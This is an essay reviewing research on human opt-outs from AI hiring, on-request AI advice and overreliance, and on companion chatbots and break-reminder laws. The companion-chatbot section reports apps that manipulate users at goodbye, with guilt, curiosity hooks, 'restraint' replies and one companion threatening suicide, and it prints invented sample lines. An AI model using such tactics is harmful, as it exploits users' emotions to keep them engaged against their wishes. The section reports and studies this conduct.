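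To find out why, Avery and colleagues asked 606 people in similar occupations to imagine receiving one of the two interview invitations. Those invited to record answers guessed that the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants, compared with 21 percent among those invited to a live interview. They also rated the recorded interview as less fair (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). They did not expect it to take more time or effort, and discomfort with technology did not clearly explain their reluctance. Jobseekers in *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* may also have held back from AI-matched jobs because they expected more competition.

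Most applicants whom PSG assigned to the AI accepted it without any choice, and they ended up with more job offers than the human group. The American and Philippine results together therefore don't show that people accept AI interviews only when they have a choice. The experiments also differ in many other ways. PSG's AI held a conversation, while the American applicants talked to a recorder. PSG's applicants wanted entry-level call-centre work, and the Americans were applying for technology jobs.

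Many applicants also drop out when the AI interview is conversational. Aka and colleagues required some of the 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to do a 30- to 40-minute interview with an AI that asked follow-up questions, and about 75 percent of those invited did not complete it. They did not invite a comparable group to a human interview at that stage, so we can't tell how many people were avoiding the AI and how many were avoiding a long interview for a job they weren't sure about.

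Neither American employer let applicants ask for a human interviewer instead. Offering that choice to a random half would have shown how many dropouts objected only to the format. Aka and colleagues treat completion as a sign of motivation, because applicants who finished the AI interview were more likely to report a new job five months later (21 to 23 percent, compared with 16 percent of those who didn't finish). That may be right on average, but without the option of a human interviewer, an employer can't tell a motivated applicant who refuses an AI interview from one who has lost interest.

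## What an opt-out is worth to job seekers when the AI makes more mistakes

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt used imaginary employers to estimate how much applicants value the option of a human. Job seekers preferred hiring systems that let them ask for a human from the start, and this preference was about as strong when the AI made few mistakes as when it made many. This suggests they wanted the opt-out for more than protection against mistakes, since otherwise they should have wanted it more when mistakes were common.

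### Choosing between two hiring systems

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that combine several randomly set features. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one matters by comparing how often people choose options with and without it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three-quarters of them said an AI had evaluated them before. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they would rather be evaluated by. This was one of the pairs:

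| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI decides alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Applicant can ask for a human at the outset | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant can have a human look again at a rejection | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor checks for bias | No | No |

An opt-out lets applicants ask for a human at the outset, and an appeal lets them have a human look again. Each system in this pair offers both, so the respondent has to weigh A's accuracy against B's human decision and explanation. In other pairs, the AI screened applicants first and a human chose among those who passed, or the error rate was 20 percent.

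### Why the error rate is a test

People might value an appeal because it corrects mistakes. Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, a system with a 10 percent error rate wrongly rejects 10, and appeals reverse 5 of those rejections. With a 30 percent error rate, appeals reverse 15. Someone who values the appeal only for correcting mistakes should therefore value it three times as much in the worse system.

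The same reasoning applies to the opt-out, but less clearly, because the respondents never learned how accurate the human recruiter was. If the human wrongly rejects 15 percent of qualified applicants, opting out raises a qualified applicant's risk of wrongful rejection when the AI's rate is 10 percent and halves it when the AI's rate is 30 percent.

People might also value an opt-out or appeal for the standing and control it gives them. There is evidence for this in research on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that people judged a process fairer if they had a say, even when it came too late to change the decision. An applicant who wants a person to hear her for the sake of standing and control has no reason to want it more when the AI makes more mistakes.

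### The opt-out's value stayed flat

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a respondent would choose a system. The last column shows how much each effect changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Feature | Added to the chance of being chosen | Change as errors rose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | |
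| A human decides, with AI advice or after AI screening | 27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.2) |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to +2.6) |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.0) |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to +3.2) |

Respondents chose 56.5 percent of the systems with an opt-out and 43.5 percent of those without one. In about half of the pairs, either both systems had an opt-out or neither did, so it couldn't affect the choice. In the other half, these figures imply that respondents picked the system with the opt-out about 63 percent of the time. In the example pair, B's human decision and explanation together add 41.5 points, while A's accuracy adds 28.5, so most respondents would probably have chosen B even though it wrongly rejects three times as many people.

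Failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none, so Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 5 points in a feature's effect would be too small to matter. They then tested whether they could rule out both a rise and a fall of that size, which amounts to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5. The opt-out passed, and would have passed with a limit of 3 points. Five points is a generous limit for a feature with an effect of 12.9 points, so the interval is more informative than the test result.

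The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much an appeal's value should have risen between the most and least accurate systems if people cared only about mistakes. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points was worth 28.5 points, or about 1.4 for each percentage point. At that rate, an appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would be worth about 7 points with the most accurate system and 21 with the least accurate, a rise of 14. The estimated rise was 0.1. Even an appeal that reversed only one mistake in ten should have gained 2.9 points, which is above the top of the interval. Such an appeal would be worth only 1.4 points with the most accurate system, but respondents valued the appeal they were offered there at 15.

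Human decision-making was the only feature that failed the equivalence test. It was worth 28.5 percentage points when the AI wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants and 23.9 when it wrongly rejected 30 percent, whereas the error-correction account predicts that its value would rise with the error rate. The drop was not statistically significant when the researchers measured effects in odds instead of percentage points, so they give it little weight.

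### When a human already decides

The opt-out was worth the same to job seekers, to within a small fraction of a point, whether a human was involved or the AI decided alone. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from about −1.8 to +1.8 points. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had predicted that the opt-out would be worth more with a human involved, because a request to a person should carry more weight in a process where people have authority. It might also have been worth less, since a human would be making the decision anyway. Appeals were worth 2.5 points more when a human was involved, but this difference also disappeared when measured in odds.

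One sensible explanation for the opt-out result is that applicants may want to avoid an AI that screens or advises as much as one that decides, although it would be a coincidence if the two preferences were equally strong. A less flattering explanation is that respondents counted each feature as a point in the system's favour without thinking about how the features worked together.

Respondents' liking for AI screening followed by a human decision also suggests this. The human sees only the applicants who got past the AI, so can't reconsider anyone it wrongly rejected. Yet this arrangement was worth 25.7 points, only 3 fewer than having a human decide on everyone with the AI's advice, and the gap did not grow as the AI made more errors. Either respondents wanted a human to decide for reasons other than catching mistakes, or they didn't notice that the human couldn't reconsider those rejections.

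### Does a flat value mean that people want autonomy?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt conclude only that their results are consistent with applicants valuing procedure partly for its own sake. The four online studies in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* also suggest this. People playing job applicants rated hiring by algorithm as less fair than hiring by people, whether or not the outcome was in their favour. But several other explanations could also account for why an opt-out is worth about the same to applicants when the AI makes more mistakes.

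The checklist explanation is hard to dismiss, even though respondents clearly read the error rate. They chose 64 percent of the systems with the lowest rate and 36 percent of those with the highest, and 92 percent correctly answered a question about whether the rate had varied. Dropping careless respondents changed no feature's effect by more than half a point. But someone can read attentively and still not ask whether an opt-out is more useful when the AI makes more mistakes. Respondents were paid an average of £0.84 for about five minutes, which left little time to consider that question for each of eight pairs.

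The accuracy of the human recruiters was also unknown. Error correction alone could explain why the opt-out was worth a constant 12.9 points only if respondents assumed that recruiters were always about 9 percentage points more accurate than the AI, however bad the AI was. Few people are likely to have assumed exactly that. Many may have had no idea how accurate the recruiters were and simply thought a human was the safer choice.

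People can feel differently about human and AI decisions when they know how accurate each is. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2022) found that 66 percent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they handed over the decision completely. Those participants were choosing whose advice to use, and job applicants may feel differently about being judged. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt could test this by adding a line with the human's error rate and varying it. If the opt-out kept its value even when people knew the human made more mistakes than the AI, that would be much stronger evidence that they value the choice itself.

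People may also prefer human reviewers because they expect to be able to influence them towards a favourable result, as Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. An applicant who hopes to influence the reviewer wants to be hired whether or not the AI's rejection was a mistake, so the error rate would matter little to her. She wants control as a way to get the job rather than because she values autonomy for its own sake.

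*Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law-review article, found that consumers are surprisingly willing to let algorithms make decisions about them, especially if the algorithm has some practical advantage. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that people chose the algorithm 52.2 percent of the time when they could keep the decision-maker they had been given or switch. The hiring experiment did not test how practical advantages affect the value of an opt-out, since the human option was free and involved no extra waiting.

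Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also suggest that respondents may have doubted that appeals would work at an employer whose system made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than stated. Either belief could hide a real interest in correcting errors.

The survey respondents were not representative of American job seekers, were not applying for anything, and could not reject both systems. When applicants in the Philippines had a real choice, most picked the AI interviewer, though a human always made the decision. The survey respondents also rated their likelihood of applying to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 out of 5) higher than their agreement that such employers have the right to decide that way (2.85). A preference for an opt-out may therefore have little effect on who applies.

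### Appeal compared with opt-out

Respondents valued an appeal slightly more than an opt-out, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two effects don't overlap. With an appeal, an applicant can wait to see whether the AI accepts her and get a second assessment if it doesn't. She also doesn't have to tell the employer in advance that she would rather avoid the AI, which might count against her. But the reviewer may defer to the AI's verdict, whereas a recruiter who handles the application from the start needn't see one.

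The experiment may understate how much an appeal matters to people who need it, because respondents chose before any decision was made. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, had people judge descriptions of decisions that companies made by algorithm. Offering an appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, while notices and impact statements generally did not help. This doesn't contradict the flat result, since Martin and Waldman varied how a decision turned out and the hiring experiment varied how often the system was wrong. But an applicant who has just been rejected may care far more about an appeal than she did beforehand, when she could still opt out.

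Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business that automates important decisions about people must let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider any information the person sends in. The requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Judging by the experiment, applicants would lose little if an employer offered a good appeal instead of an opt-out.

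Many applicants in California may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal, because an employer doesn't have to offer either one if it uses the technology solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. That exception makes sense if an exit is only meant to protect people from a system that doesn't work. The job seekers in the experiment still wanted an exit when the AI was at its most accurate. The opt-out then added 12.2 points and the appeal 15.0. But even the most accurate system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the experiment can't show whether they would want an exit from an AI that hardly ever made mistakes.

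## AI advice that appears only when asked for

An applicant who asks for a human avoids being judged by an AI. In other cases, often a person makes the decision and the AI only advises, and the risk is that the person accepts wrong advice. Hiding the advice until they ask for it gives them an opt-in for every question and might make them think first. Experiments suggest that this can work, but that people may ask for nearly every answer or miss good advice because they didn't ask.

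### Counting the advice people follow and reject

Researchers measure overreliance by giving people questions with AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. They also need to count how often people reject correct advice, which is underreliance. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants followed about 61 percent of its wrong advice and rejected about 28 percent of its correct advice.

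A design can improve one of these figures while worsening the other. With one interface in that experiment, participants followed 68 percent of the right advice and rejected 44 percent of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77 percent of the right advice but rejected only 35 percent of the wrong advice. The second group was more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. Because the AI was usually right, that group still responded correctly to more of the advice overall (67 percent against 62).

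Raees and Papangelis note that agreement alone doesn't show how AI advice influenced people. Someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Researchers therefore need a group that works without AI, or a record of each person's answer before seeing the advice.

### Buçinca's meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

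Some participants saw the advice immediately, with or without a note of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions. These showed the advice only if people clicked a button, only after they gave a first answer, or only after a 30-second wait. Each participant tried two conditions, one of which could be working without AI.

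| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 points, but people using them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that advice on request works by itself. It may have been too small to detect a difference.

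Overall accuracy barely changed, because accuracy with the forcing designs was 19 points higher on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and about 5 points lower on the rest. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with the forcing designs, a difference that could be chance.

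Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but their trust in the AI (3.72 versus 3.91) and their wish to use the system often (3.62 versus 3.78) were not significantly lower. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational: participants who trusted the AI or liked the system more did worse when the advice was wrong. Trusting people would follow wrong advice more often under any design, so the correlations may partly reflect differences between people.

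The researchers also asked how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half who enjoyed it more, the forcing designs cut overreliance from 77 to 57 percent. Among the other half, it fell from 50 to 37 percent, which could be due to chance. Both halves got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the half who enjoyed thinking more also got significantly better at the whole task, including the replacement. They were also the only ones who trusted the forcing designs less.

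### When advice on request helps

An invented example shows how giving advice only on request can reduce both overreliance and accuracy. A bank clerk decides whether each of 100 payments is fraudulent. On her own, she would get 60 right. An AI gets 80 right. When she sees its advice, she follows 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice. In the last two columns, she sees advice only if she asks, and she asks about 50 payments.

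| | Always sees the advice | Asks about a random half | Asks about the harder half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 36 of 80 | 36 of 80 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Asking at random halves her overreliance, but she makes ten fewer correct decisions because she also misses half of the good advice. The last column shows the case where she would get 80 percent of the easy payments right alone but only 40 percent of the hard ones. If she can tell them apart and asks only about the hard ones, she makes as many correct decisions as with constant advice and follows half as many wrong suggestions.

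The benefit of advice on request therefore depends on how well people know when they need help and when the AI is worth asking, and they may struggle with both. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people distinguished good advisers from bad ones only if they learned the right answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier question persuaded people as much as one that had always been right.

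People can also benefit too little from a good AI when using it is optional. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians who could use GPT-4, 74 percent for those who could not, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

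### Letting people adjust the answer

Giving people a little control over an AI's answer can make them much more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well real high-school students had done on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned them more money.

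In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, and 76 percent chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In the second, with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they could not adjust it, 71 percent when they could adjust by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles could correct little of a typical error of 17.5, and people used only 1.3 of the 2 allowed.

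People seem to have wanted some say in the result, whether or not it let them fix much. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected people to accept an imperfect model more readily if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. If that were the reason, a larger limit on adjustments should have attracted more people, and it didn't. Similarly, the loan applicants were more likely to take their loans when they had a phone number, though few of them used it. The effect isn't specific to machines, since the option to adjust also raised the share who chose another person's predictions, from 21 to 41 percent.

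Participants who could adjust the model made better predictions and earned more. They improved because they used the model, which predicted better than they did, not because they adjusted it. In a third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a way of using the model for the first ten predictions. Those who had to accept the model's predictions made the smallest errors, and those who could change them freely did significantly worse.

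The option to adjust the model would make people less accurate if the model were worse than their own judgement, because it leads more of them to use the model without improving it. People who had been able to adjust the model were also more satisfied and rated its performance higher relative to their own. In the next round, 30 percent of them chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 percent of those who had never had the option. Some of that gap may exist because people without the option hadn't made any predictions of their own, so they hadn't seen their own mistakes.

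### Language models that answer on request or automatically

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is the closest recent comparison of optional and automatic advice. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

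In one experiment, people in the AI groups had to ask to see the model's answer, and in the next, the answer appeared automatically. Each experiment also had groups without AI. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| | Advice on request (843 people) | Automatic advice (853 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 28% | 27% |
| Correct with AI | 11% | 7% |
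| Correct with AI and money at stake | 16% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, without AI | 32% | 35% |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 2% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, with AI and money at stake | 8% | 7% |

Having to ask for the AI's advice protected people very little, because they asked for it on about 5.3 of the six questions, and still on about 4.5 when money was at stake. In another of the experiments, people's confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when they could consult the AI, even though they got fewer answers right.

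The researchers tested advice on request and advice shown automatically in separate experiments instead of assigning people at random to one or the other, which weakens the comparison. The results without AI were almost identical, so the two groups of participants probably didn't differ much. The design also can't show whether people would miss good advice by not asking, because almost none of the AI's advice was good. The questions were also ones that one particular model tended to get wrong, while GPT-5.5 and other leading models got most of them right fairly often.

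In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI while solving reasoning problems, and secretly varied whether its answers were right. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people consulted the AI more than half the time and, when they did, adopted its wrong answers over 80 percent of the time. According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article, accuracy rose by about 25 points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with working alone. People who trusted AI more, or enjoyed thinking less, deferred to it more.

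Shaw argues in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that showing people an AI's answer tests something different from letting them decide whether and how to consult it. He is right that optional access is closer to how people use chatbots. But the people who consult an AI are probably those most inclined to believe it, so self-selection may inflate the 80 percent figure. The experiments also had no condition in which everyone saw the AI's answer automatically, so there is nothing to compare the figure with.

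Training may not be enough to protect people who consult an AI voluntarily from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared physicians who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with physicians who received only correct ones. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that physicians who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9 percent, and the others scored 14 points lower.

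Advice on request has an advantage in user satisfaction. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, reports that users prefer AI that acts only when told to, and that whether an AI waits to be told affects their satisfaction, sense of control and trust. This does not mean that they use such an AI more carefully. People also do not seem to check automatic answers much. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 people in the United States for a month and found that they clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries in only about 1 percent of visits. The study observed ordinary searches, so the low click rate could mean overreliance or simply that the summaries had answered easy questions.

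### Help on request while learning

Correct advice can hinder learning even when people get it only on request. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess club members. Everyone practised on an app that automatically flagged important positions without showing the best move. A random half could also press a button to see that move. Players with the button improved by 30 percent, and players without it by 64 percent.

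According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, players used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three or four moves. In interviews, they said they knew overusing it would hurt their learning. They also completed fewer training games and felt less accomplished. The experiment compared optional answers with no answers, so it doesn't show whether automatic answers would have been worse. It does show that people may overuse help even when they know they shouldn't.

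Limits on when people can ask for AI help can backfire, though that finding seems to favour them. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text before a test. Some had no AI, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some got the tutor only after reading alone for 10 minutes. The researchers expected the delay to help. Instead, students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with no AI, while students who had to wait scored only 0.13 above, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

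Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, whereas the others used it gradually. The tutor answered questions about a text that students still had to understand, while the chess button replaced the thinking that players were practising. These differences could explain why free access helped the students but hurt the chess players, as could the length of the experiments.

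It is also unclear which kind of forcing design works best for people who check AI-written plans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several, and most of the differences between them in accuracy and overreliance could be due to chance.

### What an upfront opt-out would change

These experiments vary whether advice appears for each question or how much people can change it. None gives a random group the chance to turn the AI off before starting and then measures how much wrong advice everyone follows, so they don't show whether an upfront opt-out reduces overreliance. A bank could run such a test on an assistant that helps customers plan their budgets. Some customers would get the assistant with no opt-out, some would get it with an opt-out, some would have to choose whether to use it, and some would get no assistant. The bank would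 plant harmless errors in practice questions.

The bank would have to count everyone in each group, including customers who turned the assistant off. Suppose 30 of every 100 customers are wary and would follow 40 percent of wrong advice, while the other 70 are trusting and would follow 80 percent. Without an opt-out, 68 of the 100 would follow a given piece of wrong advice. If all the wary customers opted out, only 56 would follow it, but the rate among those still using the assistant would rise to 80 percent. A bank that looked only at those users would wrongly conclude that the opt-out had increased overreliance.

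The opt-out would mainly protect customers who were already careful, and they would also lose the assistant's good advice. If the offer reassured trusting customers, as the phone number may have reassured loan applicants, they could follow even more than 80 percent of the wrong advice.

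## Companion chatbots, goodbyes and reminders to take a break

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend or romantic partner. People leave them partway through an interaction, rather than opting out before it starts, as a customer might with a budgeting assistant. They can close the app at any moment and don't need to be told so. But some say goodbye first, and the app's reply can make it harder to leave.

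### How apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those with two newer companion chatbots. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and among some of the longest, more than half did.

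They then tested how six popular companion apps reply to goodbyes, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Invented example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "Off already? It's barely nine o'clock." | 34% |
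| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the companion | "The evenings are so empty without you." | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: questions that demand an answer | "Why now? Who are you going to see?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: a hook to make the user stay | "I wrote you a poem. Shall I read it first?" | 16% |
| Restraint: the user needs permission to go | "*locks the door* You can go when I say so." | 13% |
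| Ignoring the goodbye | "So, which film shall we watch next?" | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies combined tactics. On PolyBuzz, 59 percent of replies were manipulative, compared with 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 27 percent on Character.AI and 14 percent on Chai. The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for these five apps. It leaves out the sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which had no manipulative replies. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31 percent.

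The replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show that the companies planned them. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters picked at random, and some of these may be clingy because somebody wrote them that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, training or optimisation. But most of these companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they have little reason to remove the behaviour.

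### What the replies did to people

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye chosen from a list. They randomly received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could stay in the chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange that ended with one of the same manipulative replies or with a neutral reply blander than the one in the main experiment, and rated their reactions out of 100. The table combines results from both experiments.

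| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app | Wish to warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times as much engagement, which amounted to about 80 extra seconds. In some of their extra messages, people were still trying to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, 75 percent said again that they were going, and 43 percent were polite about it.

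The hook kept people chatting by making them curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. It kept people just as long after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry, as reactance would predict, and angry people wrote more but didn't stay longer.

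The more heavy-handed the reply, the more participants wanted to quit the app. Restraint and emotional neglect raised the wish to quit by 28 and 24 points, while the hook, which held people longest, did not raise it. A company that tracks only cancellations would therefore have reason to replace threatening replies with teasing ones. When they read the hook, participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but not by enough to put them off the app. The HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

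None of these experiments measured trust itself. The wish to quit also came from people imagining an app they had never used, so it is weak evidence of what someone would do after a year with a companion chatbot.

### Goodbyes in longer relationships

Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the experiment, but 15 minutes is a short time for guilt to develop. Some long-term users do feel it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a woman who credited her companion with helping to keep her alive, then told it she felt guilty for not spending more time with it.

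Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and read chat logs from 13 of them. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. One man tried to leave a platform and went back because the characters seemed so lifelike. Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

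For users like these, leaving may still be painful even when it takes one tap. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on research that compares the distress of losing an attachment with bereavement, which suggests that how a companion behaves at the end matters as much as whether the user can leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, proposes a design rule called ease of exit, under which conversations should end naturally and the chatbot should show no jealousy, neediness or distress when the user goes.

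### Systems that suggest stopping

Some systems instead suggest that users take a break. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would show break reminders during long sessions, starting on 4 August 2025. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* describes a sample pop-up that asked whether this was a good time for a break. Stopping was the default, but users could continue with one click on "Keep chatting". OpenAI did not announce how often the pop-up would appear.

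The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for customer service, such as the bank's assistant. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For users of any age, the operator must have a protocol that refers people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

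According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an earlier version of the bill would have required reminders for all users and reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. The enacted law has neither provision. It requires operators to suggest a break every three hours but doesn't cover what a companion may reply when the user takes one.

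Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists similar laws elsewhere. Since November 2025, New York has required regular notices that a companion chatbot is not human. Companion-chatbot laws in Washington and Oregon take effect on 1 January 2027, and broader laws on conversational AI take effect in Nebraska and Idaho on 1 July 2027.

California and New York have since moved beyond reminders for children. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It will impose time limits on minors, whereas reminders let children decide when to stop. It will also require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

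ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, New York will bar companion chatbots from suggesting to under-18s that they have emotions or a real relationship with the child, and from using flattery or encouraging secrecy. A reply such as "the evenings are so empty without you" looks like a violation. An offer to read a poem aloud might not be one, although hooks of that kind kept people in the chat longest.

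According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), draft rules in China required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to end promptly when a user asked to leave by button or keyword. China adopted final measures in April 2026, and they came into force on 15 July.

### Do reminders work?

No published trial seems to have tested break reminders in a chatbot, so the nearest evidence comes from phones. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a six-week field experiment with 280 users of One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens and lets them cancel. Participants opened those apps 57 percent less often. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks.

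Chatbot reminders are more like the smartwatch prompts than like One Sec, because they interrupt people who are already absorbed. People who join a One Sec trial may also want to cut down, whereas a 15-year-old gets a legally required reminder without asking for it. The reminders will most likely have a small effect that wears off as users learn to click past them.

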